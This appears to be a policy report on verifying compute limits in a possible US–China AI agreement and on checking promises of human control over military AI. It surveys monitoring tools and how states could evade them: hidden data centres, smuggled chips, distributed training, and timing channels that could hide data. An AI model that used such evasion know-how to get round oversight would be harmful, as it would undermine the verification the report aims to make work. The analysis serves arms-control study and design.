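| Satellites | A large data centre exists | Little that rivals cannot already see | In use |
| Electricity records | A site draws steady power day and night | Other industrial activity | Records exist, but sharing them is an idea |
| Chip register | Who owns how many chips, and where | Supplies, shortages and military targets | Partial data, no international register |
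| On-site inspection | The declared chips are in place | Layout, suppliers and security | Usable now, with permission |
| Network monitoring | Chips cannot easily train together, or results cannot easily leave | Little, if the device works as intended | Detailed designs |
| Re-running declared work | The developer did the computation it declared | Model, data and code, if the checking site leaks | Research methods, no jointly trusted site |
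| Power sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did | How busy the site is | Idea, using familiar sensors |
| Features built into chips | Which code ran on which data | Little by design, a lot if someone breaks the security | Early versions exist, not secure enough |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation, if someone talks | Whatever else that person knows | Usable now, reliability unknown |

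### Watching from outside

A state can look for data centres with its national technical means, such as satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. These sites are recognisable by their cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites are harder to spot because a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

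The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, whose software recognised every larger data centre in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they don't publish their limits. The 29,000 chips in the example would probably stand out if they were in one place and nobody tried to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

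Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres, since a data centre uses nearly as much power at night as during the day. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A foreign government would also need the power company's cooperation to see the records. Even complete information about a site and its power supply would not show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

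An intercepted message or a human source might reveal a hidden site, but the government that obtained this evidence might be unable to show it to anyone else without losing the source. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include no method for finding hidden sites.

### Following the chips

With a register, inspectors could avoid some of this searching by recording each chip at the factory and following it to a data centre. Few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

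Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for data centres, because better methods of distributed training allow many separate data centres to train a model together. Satellite surveillance might miss thirty sites of 1,000 chips each, but a chip register would still include all 30,000.

At the data centre, inspectors would count the chips and check a random sample against the register. They could install cameras to make it harder to move chips between visits. Baker and colleagues also suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the design of nuclear facilities during construction to make sure there are no hidden rooms. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately, in the sense that the technology is ready. Permission would be much harder to get.

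### Finding out what the chips do

Inspectors who have counted every chip still need to know how the owner uses them. One simple method is to limit the connections between groups of chips, because chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving each group of, say, 128 chips fast internal links but only a slow connection to the outside. Each group could then run a chatbot but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables without reading any data. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens this method.

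Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, offer a more ambitious design for a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would work like this:

1. The device removes small variations in the form and timing of messages, which someone could use to hide information.
2. It computes a digital fingerprint of the contents and sends only the fingerprint to the inspectors. The owner keeps the contents.
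3. The inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random.
4. The owner sends the matching contents to a secure facility, which checks them against the declared work without showing them to the inspectors.

The owner receives a copy of everything sent to the inspectors and can confirm that it contains no secrets. Neither China nor the United States has to trust a processor that the other made, which is a considerable advantage. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. That is cheap by the standards of arms control, and building one would be a sensible next step.

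However, the device is only meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving by cable. It would not stop the run itself, and guards would still have to watch for anyone carrying the results out. The design also leaves the secure facility in step 4 to others.

Inspectors can check a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer keeps the data and code and saves copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors choose a few stretches at random and have a trusted computer repeat the calculation from one saved copy to the next. If the results closely match the saved copies, the developer probably did that part of the training as declared. The match may not be exact, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. A dishonest developer might exploit that margin or invent records that pass the test,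 so inspectors need further checks.

The trusted computer would hold some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and guard the machines, and that the inspected side control the building around them and limit the information that leaves it, perhaps to a pass or fail. They list building such a site among the remaining tasks.

Confirming one declared training run doesn't rule out an undeclared one. Inspectors could use power sensors to estimate the chips' total computation, then subtract what the developer declared. The 29,000-chip site in the example does about 10²⁴ FLOP a day. If the sensors showed 100 days of computation and the developer could explain only 95, about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be unaccounted for. That hardly matters if the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is five times a limit of 10²⁴. Sensors on every chip would be more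 precise than one per rack, but inspectors might have to install millions of them.

**On-chip verification.** A chip could keep a signed record of the code and data it used. Scher and Thiergart add that the speed of its responses to servers around the world could help prove its location, although anyone who extracted its secret key could fake the responses. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which is designed to let one party test another's model without either seeing the other's material. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

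The security of this technology is not yet good enough for a treaty. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and privacy-preserving checks among the tools that international proposals depend on but that do not yet exist at the necessary standard. Some proposals would also make chips stop working without regular approval, and each government would worry that the other could use this to switch off its data centres.

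### Relying on people

A large training project involves many people, and a single one of them could reveal a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If 200 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%.

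Colleagues do not decide independently whether to report a violation, and a government planning to cheat would choose a small, loyal team. AI may also take over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who know enough to report one. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, with questions limited to an agreed subject. China's Counter-Espionage Law would make such meetings much harder there, so Chinese inspectors would probably learn more from staff in the United States than American inspectors would in China.

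### Counting China's chips

A register that began at TSMC would miss the chips that China makes for itself. To cover those, inspectors would have to visit Chinese factories, or Beijing would have to declare its production, which it has reason to keep secret. Inspectors also couldn't rely on the chips' own records, because neither side would trust records from chips made by the other's companies, such as Huawei and Nvidia. Separate sensors and network devices make more sense, because both sides can examine them.

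Domestic Chinese chips might be easier to find by their power use. If a Chinese chip used twice as much electricity as an H100 for the same work, the example run would draw 80 megawatts instead of 40.

The American count also omits smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China.

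In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), a written submission to the committee, Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. His denial covered Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the hearing. He said Nvidia had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. Senators pressed Huang on how many chips might have reached China. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, examined what the hearing had left unanswered.

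The number of smuggled chips matters more than the admission, because a few hundred would make little difference to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, while 29,000 would be enough for the whole example run, despite being only about 0.14% of the world's stock. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips worldwide may remain unaccounted for after further tracing. That gives a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is far too high to be reassuring.

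China could fill much of this gap by declaring the smuggled chips. But a serial number could lead American investigators back to the first buyer, so Beijing would probably want an amnesty for past purchases. Washington would dislike rewarding smugglers, and would have to decide whether punishing them mattered more than finding the chips.

Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, and Mollman reports that American lawmakers worry about this as well. An inspector could count every chip in China correctly and still miss a training run in Malaysia. Host countries would therefore have to take part, and their data centres would have to report large customers to a common register. Otherwise a developer could rent 10,000 chips in each of three countries without any host seeing the whole run. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare require computing providers to check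 who their customers are.

State data centres that foreigners cannot enter are the hardest to check. China and the United States would be very unlikely to admit each other's inspectors to their military computing centres. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem at missile factories under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Inspectors stayed outside the gates, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles as they left. At a data centre, inspectors could watch deliveries, power lines and network cables. This would put an upper bound on how many chips the site could run, without revealing what the chips were doing.

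That uncertainty matters more when the limit is lower. A closed five-megawatt site could run about 3,600 chips. At the speed assumed above, they would need more than two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only about eight days to reach 10²⁴. Two governments could therefore exempt a few small military sites without much risk if they agreed on a limit of 10²⁶, but at 10²⁴ a single exemption could defeat the agreement.

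### A draft treaty with two inspectors

The most detailed proposal for a strict limit comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop the development of AI that could destroy humanity until scientists know how to make it safe. They acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. It is useful mainly because it says who would check what:

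- **Declaring chips.** Within 120 days, each country puts every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site. It gives a joint technical body a register of these chips and updates it at least every 90 days.
- **Approving training.** Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are forbidden. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse.
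- **Monitoring use.** Inspectors, cameras, sensors and repeated calculations show what the chips are doing. If the technical body can't get enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off.
- **Checking independently.** The United States and China each run their own verification effort, using their intelligence services. The technical body must give both of them everything it learns.
- **Visiting suspected sites.** A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of an approved request, up to 20 times a year.

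Independent checking is the best feature for two governments that distrust each other, since neither has to accept an international official's word. The rule on suspected sites is much weaker because an inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A similar rule would not work with only two members, but the negotiators could give each country a fixed number of inspections that the other cannot refuse.

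Sensitive government sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might see this as unfair. The larger difficulty is the low limit, as the example chip shows:

| Limit on one run | H100s needed for 100 days | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | Probably, unless someone hides it |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | Probably not |
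| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | No |

The chips for the last row would fit in three shipping containers, so the MIRI draft would depend heavily on registers, inspectors and informants. The draft sets its limit out of caution, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. But the limit is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft gives for DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, so it would forbid new models on that scale as well as those at today's frontier.

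### Objections to counting compute

Under the MIRI draft, developers would have to give up more capable models, and the United States would give up its lead. These losses would probably outweigh the cost of the equipment. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%. People who share that estimate may think the sacrifice is worthwhile, but most governments evidently don't. A rule that only required developers to declare and test models above 10²⁶ FLOP would demand a much smaller sacrifice, and inspectors could leave smaller data centres alone.

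The MIRI draft would intrude on some AI researchers by tracking their employment and letting American and Chinese officials interview them, in addition to putting secrets at data centres at risk. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that uncontrolled superintelligence could concentrate power far more. Only readers who already expect superintelligence soon will find this persuasive. Baker and colleagues restrict verification to very large computing projects, which leaves much less room for abuse.

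**More efficient training.** Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today would take about 9,700 in a year, 3,200 in two years and 1,100 in three. The cluster needed after one year would already be slightly too small for satellites to detect reliably. Faster efficiency gains or faster chips would shorten this timetable.

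The MIRI draft responds by restricting research into better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments could check compliance with such restrictions, and acknowledges that work of this kind could also help people evade them. Research is harder to monitor than a big training run because a few people can do important work with ordinary computers. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. Their more modest aim is to use verification to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This seems more realistic, although it would help little if some capabilities have no good defence.

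**Computation after training.** A limit on the initial training run misses much of what developers now do to improve a model, such as training it further on tasks with checkable answers and letting it work longer on each question. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that governments might eventually have to monitor both. The MIRI draft caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP but does not cap the computation used to run them.

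The use of AI models is difficult to police because a dangerous project can look like an ordinary service. Thousands of copies of a model designing a cyberattack may load the chips about as heavily as thousands of copies answering customers, and the slow connections that Scher and Thiergart propose would allow both. Inspectors would have to examine what people asked the model to do, which would expose far more than a count of chips. Scher and colleagues cite this as a reason to impose limits before anyone trains a model that would be dangerous to use.

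## Checking promises of human control over military AI

Counting every chip in a military data centre would not show an inspector whether a person approves the strikes that its software recommends. China and the United States have twice promised human control, over nuclear weapons in the Lima statement of 2024 and over military decisions in general in the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

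### What would break each promise

Judged by the five questions, the Lima statement is clear about its scope and the Shenzhen understanding is not, and neither provides for evidence or a penalty. Some cases show which words cause the trouble:

| What happens | Lima | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Software launches a nuclear missile after losing contact with the leadership | Breach | Breach |
| AI wrongly reports incoming missiles, and the president orders a nuclear strike | No breach | No breach |
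| A warship's guns fire at incoming missiles by themselves, in a mode the captain switched on | Outside its scope | Breach if "any" decision counts, but not if only "major" ones do |
| An officer approves 500 targets that AI has chosen, with one click | Outside its scope | Probably no breach, since the officer was "involved" |
| An officer launches drones that then pick their own targets in a city | Outside its scope | Depends on what "autonomous" means |

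The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system would still formally be in control. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026), the Tsinghua scholar who defended the incident channel, describes the Lima consensus more broadly, as always keeping nuclear weapons under human control, which could extend to the warning systems. But Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and suggests breaking nuclear systems into steps and agreeing on red lines. For example, the two governments might let AI scan radar data, require people to check every warning against a separate sensor, and keep AI out of the transmission of launch orders.

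The two governments define "autonomous" differently. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) defines autonomy as the absence of human intervention "during the entire process of executing a task". The drones in the last row are autonomous by the American definition, but arguably not by the Chinese one if an officer can call them back. Trump and Xi could therefore both have sincerely agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major operations while having different weapons in mind.

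"Major" has no public definition. A single shot at a coastguard ship in the South China Sea uses little force but could start a war, while a raid on fifty empty trucks in a desert uses more force but probably could not.

### Deciding and confirming

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more, saw no confirmation from ground radar, and reported a false alarm. In March 2003 the computer of an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing the two airmen aboard. They were in control, as Petrov had been, but they accepted the computer's classification instead of making their own judgement.

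An officer can decide for himself only if he has time, some evidence other than the machine's own conclusion, and the ability to refuse without ruining his career. If he lacks any of these, he is mostly confirming the machine's conclusion.

The time officers have for each decision is the easiest part of human control to calculate. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying the Guardian's reporting, cites media investigations that found the US military was aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, spending ten minutes on each decision would take about 167 officers working at once, while a team of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, would allow either arrangement.

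Planting deliberate mistakes among a machine's recommendations is a better test of human control than measuring the share that officers reject, because a low share could mean that the machine is usually right. Suppose two crews each see 200 recommendations, of which 20 are deliberately wrong, and each crew rejects 20. The first rejects 16 of the wrong ones and four sound ones, so it is clearly judging them. The second rejects two wrong ones and 18 sound ones, which is 10% of each and no better than rejecting at random. An army could learn something useful from running this test on its own crews even if it never showed anyone the results.

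### Why inspectors would learn so little

The same drone can often work with or without human approval, and the difference may be one setting in its software. Even if an inspector read the code, the owner could change that setting on every drone with an update the next day.

The bigger problem is wartime, when the enemy may jam a drone's radio link. A drone that needs human permission to attack cannot attack once its link is jammed, so both armed forces have a strong reason to build a mode that doesn't require permission and keep it for emergencies. An inspector who found such a mode could not conclude that the promise had been broken, because the promise only restricts the mode's use.

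Nuclear command is even less open to inspection, because anyone who learned how a launch order travels from the president to a submarine would also learn where to interrupt it.

Records of human approval might help after a disputed incident. A military could log each approval of a strike and give the other side a digital fingerprint of the entry. If a drone then fired on the wrong ship, the military could hand over the entry itself, and the other side could use the fingerprint to check that it had not been edited. This would not show whether the officer had looked at the screen before approving the strike, and it would not cover strikes that nobody logged.

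### What the two armed forces could show each other

This leaves measures that give weaker evidence but that both sides might accept:

| Measure | What it can show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of doctrine and authorisation rules | Who is supposed to approve which strikes | A secret order or wartime exception overrides the rule |
| Shared definitions | What both sides think they promised | The words match but the practice doesn't |
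| Descriptions of testing | Which failures a military looks for | Units skip the tests when they are in a hurry |
| Observation of exercises | That a crew can work with human approval | The host shows its best crew and its slowest mode |
| Rules for unmanned encounters | How each side's craft behave near the other's | Careful behaviour doesn't reveal who, or what, is steering |

The United States has already published much of the doctrine it could offer. The Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not mean that a person must approve every strike, and it describes how senior officials review new autonomous weapons. The Chinese army has no known public counterpart. A Chinese diplomat promised in February 2026 that China would "maintain policy transparency" as it brings AI into its armed forces, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and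 China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Publishing the rank of the officer who must approve a strike by an autonomous drone would be a good start and would reveal very little to an enemy.

The two sides can best define human control by working through specific cases. China's 2022 paper supports exchanges through case studies and scenario workshops, so Beijing would have little basis for rejecting the method as foreign. Officers from both sides could read the same description of a drone that loses its radio link two minutes from its target, separately write down who must approve the strike, and compare answers. They might lie, but to do so they would have to invent a consistent set of rules on the spot.

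Governments are more secretive about testing. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires China to review whether new weapons are lawful. The United States never ratified the treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The Lieber Institute essay *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), by Gerald Mako of Cambridge University, finds that Beijing reveals very little about its reviews and that other major powers do not reveal much more. Each side could describe how it tests whether operators notice a machine's mistakes, without naming the weapon or giving the scores.

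Observing exercises has a good precedent in Europe. Under the Stockholm agreement of 1986, NATO and Warsaw Pact countries had to invite foreign observers to any exercise with at least 17,000 troops. Observers could count tanks, which made surprise attacks harder to prepare. Human control over decisions is harder to observe. An observer in a drone control room would need to see the operator's screen, which would also reveal a great deal of other information. The planted-error test would make the visit more informative, provided that the visitors chose which recommendations to falsify.

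American law is also an obstacle. A 1999 statute bars the Pentagon from holding military exchanges that would inappropriately expose Chinese officers to advanced American capabilities, including surveillance and joint combat operations. The law leaves some room, since the Chinese navy took part in the American-led RIMPAC exercises in 2014 and 2016, before Washington withdrew its invitation in 2018. On military matters, Sun prefers to deepen the agreed principles first and leave the details to scholars and retired officers.

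### When unmanned craft meet

Rules for encounters have a large advantage over the other measures because each side collects its own evidence. In March 2023 a Russian fighter damaged an American drone over the Black Sea, forcing the Americans to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The Pentagon then published video from the drone's camera, which showed the jet spraying fuel at it and coming extremely close.

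China and the United States agreed on rules for encounters between their warships in 2014 and added rules for military aircraft in 2015. Both sets of rules were designed for crews who can see the danger and talk by radio. Unmanned craft change the incentives because harassing one puts nobody on board at risk. In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the sea near the Philippines while its mother ship was close by, and returned it five days later.

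An addition to these rules could require unmanned craft to broadcast their nationality and keep a minimum distance, and forbid crews from ramming, seizing or jamming them. It should also specify what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator, such as climbing to a set height and flying home, so that the other side doesn't mistake a malfunction for an attack. The officers who already meet under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement could draft the addition.

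Human control is not always safer when military drones meet. If two drones fly straight at each other, each at 300 km/h, they close the last two kilometres in 12 seconds, which is too short for their remote pilots to consult anyone. The rules should allow software to steer a drone away from a collision but forbid it from firing weapons.

A drone patrol that kept its distance for a year would show that the rules work, but not that a person was flying the drone, because it could broadcast "under remote control" when it wasn't. This hardly matters for preventing collisions, but it would matter if someone cited the good record as proof that the Shenzhen understanding was working.

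### What each government has signed

Both governments had chances to put human control in writing with other countries:

| Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Launched it | Did not endorse it |
| REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed the outcome | Endorsed the outcome |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed the outcome | Did not |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not | Did not |
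| UN vote on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| UN weapons conference, November 2026 | Reluctant to accept a binding treaty | Open to a new protocol |

The Political Declaration is a non-binding US text that more than 50 states had endorsed by late 2024. Under it, senior officials should oversee high-risk uses of military AI, and states should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version, in February 2023, also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States left that out of the version it opened for endorsement that November, a year before Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima.

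The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that support has fallen: more than 60 countries endorsed the Seoul document, but only 40 had endorsed the one from A Coruña by late February. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Foreign Ministry, now lists 45 countries, including three with nuclear weapons (France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom). It does not mention nuclear decisions, although an expert commission had recommended a binding agreement on them. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that tension between Washington and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign.

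The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 member states can block a decision. In September 2026, its expert group reached consensus on a description of autonomous weapons and a requirement for human judgement and control. The group's chair called this "a monumental result", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. China, Russia and the United States all let the text through, so American and Chinese officials who want a definition for the Shenzhen understanding could start from it.

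The full conference ended on November 21, two days after Trump met Xi, with an agreement only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats complained that Russia filibustered, while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. The Americans told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control that week, but they remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

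### What China would ban

China sounds like the more willing of the two. In China's *Working paper* (2025) it called the convention the most appropriate forum for autonomous weapons. At the UN General Assembly that year, China supported a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". But the weapons it proposes to ban are very unusual ones. They would have all five of these features:

- enough explosive or other means to kill;
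- no human intervention or control during the whole task;
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started;
- killing regardless of conditions and targets;
- learning that expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

No sensible commander would buy a weapon that could kill his own troops and that he couldn't switch off. A manufacturer could also escape the ban by adding an off switch. Lawfare made a similar point in 2018, when China first set out these features, warning that such a narrow ban could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise the weapons it left out. Mako finds that the criteria had not changed by the 2025 talks.

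Other definitions are much broader. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) counts any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A drone that hunts for tanks by itself but obeys a recall order is autonomous under that definition, but is not on China's banned list. This is why negotiators argue over single words. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a 2025 dispute over "identify". If the rules apply only to weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves, they may not cover a weapon that picks from a list drawn up by humans.

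China's paper says people must be able to suspend the weapons it would allow "at any time", a stricter requirement than critics usually notice. No one could guarantee this for a drone under heavy jamming. Taken literally, the requirement goes further than the Pentagon's directive. But the paper lets each country choose its own measures, and Mako reads China's position as closer to supervision, where a person watches and can step in, than to requiring a person to approve each strike.

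China's conduct has sometimes undercut its diplomacy. In April 2018 its delegation announced support for a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) noted that the Chinese air force publicised a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day. The announcement and the contest were technically consistent, because a ban on use would still let countries develop such weapons.

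### The value of a promise nobody can check

Critics say promises of human control over military AI restrain only the countries that intend to keep them. According to a summary by Geopolitechs, Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang uses a version of this argument to explain why neither country signed in A Coruña. Jin argues that military AI is too secret to verify, so each side fears that the other will sign and cheat. Defenders answer that a promise can shape an army's own procedures and give officials a standard to cite, and that both sides give up little by making it if they already want human control.

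How much a side loses by keeping its promise while the other cheats depends on the weapon. If China secretly let software decide on a nuclear strike, the United States would be in more danger, but it would gain nothing by doing the same, because an American president wants to keep that decision whatever Xi does. Air defence is different, because a crew that waits for approval may die if an enemy that cheats shoots first. The critics are therefore mostly wrong about Lima but have a much stronger case on Shenzhen, at least if "any" decision is meant literally.

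The record since Lima gives the defenders some support. The principle survived a change of president, and Trump agreed to a broader version of the principle even though he had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Officials also cite the standard. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Chinese defence spokesperson, Jiang Bin, insisted that people must control all relevant weapons. Jiang was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Officials can cite a standard against a rival more easily than against their own military, and no official in either country is publicly known to have used the Lima statement to stop a project at home.

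There is little evidence that the Lima statement changed procedures in either country. A month after Lima, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. But the Pentagon had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in 2022, and the House had begun work on the bill months before the two leaders met. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against a UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained, according to RSIS, so the statement didn't make either government more willing to accept the subject in a wider forum. Nobody has publicly shown that either country broke the promise, but outsiders would be unlikely to know if one had.

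A vague promise can also do harm. The American delegates in Geneva could point to the leaders' conversation while resisting a treaty, and a planner who believed the Shenzhen understanding might prepare less for an enemy that ignored it. The promise also doesn't address the mistakes that seem most likely. For example, humans were involved throughout when an analyst's AI-written report nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026.

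The defenders' claim about procedures can be tested for the United States. If the Shenzhen understanding affects Pentagon policy, the next version of the Pentagon's public directive should define which operations are "major" and what an officer must do to be "involved" in them. No one can apply the same test to China's army until China publishes its rules.
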